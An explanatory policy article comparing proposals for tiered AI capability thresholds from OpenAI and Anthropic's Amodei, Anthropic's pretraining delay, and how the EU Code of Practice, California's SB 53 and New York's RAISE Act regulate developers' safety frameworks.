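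OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal on 30 November. They want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Altman and Brockman give no numbers for the thresholds or for how well a developer must be able to monitor its models.

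Their reason resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and a company that is more careful than its competitors is at a disadvantage. A common threshold would require the same safeguards (S) of every developer at the same capability level (c), so none could use a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse.

A single general scale would fix some faults of domain-specific thresholds, including their tendency to miss dangerous combinations of abilities. A limit on general ability applies even if nobody has predicted which dangerous skill comes next. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining, without waiting for a finished model or recruiting volunteers for a laboratory trial.

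With a limit based on perplexity, nobody would have to judge how much of a speed-up in AI research is due to automation, as they do for Anthropic's threshold. Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks progress regardless of how much of the work AI did. If AI systems discovered a burst of better pretraining methods, the resulting models would reach the limit sooner.

But a developer could get around a perplexity limit by stopping pretraining just short of it and putting the remaining computing power into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI would have to catch this with its "other evaluations," which would presumably include tests in particular domains, with their usual problems. The scale also doesn't show how intelligent a model is compared with people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. People don't read by assigning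 probabilities to the next token, so no point on the scale naturally corresponds to human intelligence.

Developers also can't use a general scale to decide which safeguards to build. Two models with the same perplexity may need different protection if one has access to a laboratory and the other only answers questions. The monitorability test partly makes up for this, because it checks whether a particular safety method still works. In OpenAI's scheme, perplexity would determine when to run that check. This is a more modest use than measuring danger, and perplexity could be fairly good for it even if a given score meant slightly different things at different companies. It would work best alongside the domain thresholds, because a company that replaced them with perplexity could miss a model that is weak in general but very good at designing pathogens.

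### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their statement. He thinks companies need to slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

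The fifth element of Amodei's proposal is a capability-tiered framework run by the government. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. An earlier Anthropic proposal used computing power to decide which developers the rules would cover, starting at 10²⁵ operations for companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted to move to capability-based criteria eventually, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

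If an agency set the thresholds, developers would no longer decide both where the thresholds are and whether their own models have crossed them. The thresholds would still be hard to set and test, and the agency would know less about the models than the developers do. Outside evaluators could reduce that disadvantage.

Under the fourth element, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this version an experiment.

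A fixed wait matters most when development is fast. OpenAI's framework puts a generation of models in 2024 at about 20 weeks. If work on each generation could begin only after the wait for the previous one had ended, the number of generations in a year would be:

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 weeks | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
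| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

Under the 90-day rule, a company that could build a model generation in a week would complete fewer than four a year. Anthropic's 14-day rule would allow that company 17 a year, and would barely slow a company working at the 2024 pace. In practice, both rules would slow development less than this, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

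A waiting period protects some of the time needed to build the next tier's safeguards, even if nobody knows where the thresholds are. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as much more capable and which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training. It wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the models' alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Constantin reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models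 until its misuse classifiers improved.

Meeting the AI research threshold probably didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a prospectus filed on 26 October, two weeks before the determination. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore delayed a model when its policy didn't clearly require it to, which counts against the prediction that dropping the pause commitment would mean no pauses.

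This is weak evidence, though, because outsiders can't verify the original start date and Anthropic decides when its new standard has been met. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts that it could be enforced effectively. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid in them, and that somebody has to decide whether a report is good enough. He also thinks the outside evaluators now working at AI companies haven't received the full "employee-like access" that was promised.

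### What the law already requires

The EU comes closest to requiring tiers by law. Companies can choose to sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

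A signatory therefore can't leave the next tier completely blank. A promise to halt until the company has written a standard, as in OpenAI's framework, would be hard to defend as a description of safeguards. But the description only has to be "at a high level", so a sentence about stronger classifiers and better security might be enough. The code also requires only one unreached tier, so a signatory can leave the tiers beyond it open.

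The code also covers more risks than some of the frameworks. Signatories must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, and OpenAI's framework has none for manipulation, so neither would satisfy this requirement alone.

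California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the honesty of developers' safety frameworks more strictly than their content. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what safeguards they apply. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require them. It sets no thresholds of its own and doesn't require a developer to describe a tier it hasn't reached.

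SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment under this rule, as long as it explained why. But a developer must follow the framework it has published, and it can't make materially false statements about whether it has done so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

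Penalizing companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises to halt at a threshold and then continues may have broken the law, but almost anything it does will satisfy a promise to take "appropriate measures". Such penalties work best when something else, such as the EU's requirement to include a tier not yet reached, prevents companies from committing to very little.

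New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic has responded to these laws by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company may be willing to set itself more ambitious goals in a policy that a prosecutor can't enforce. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic can change the tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy without giving the state a reason.
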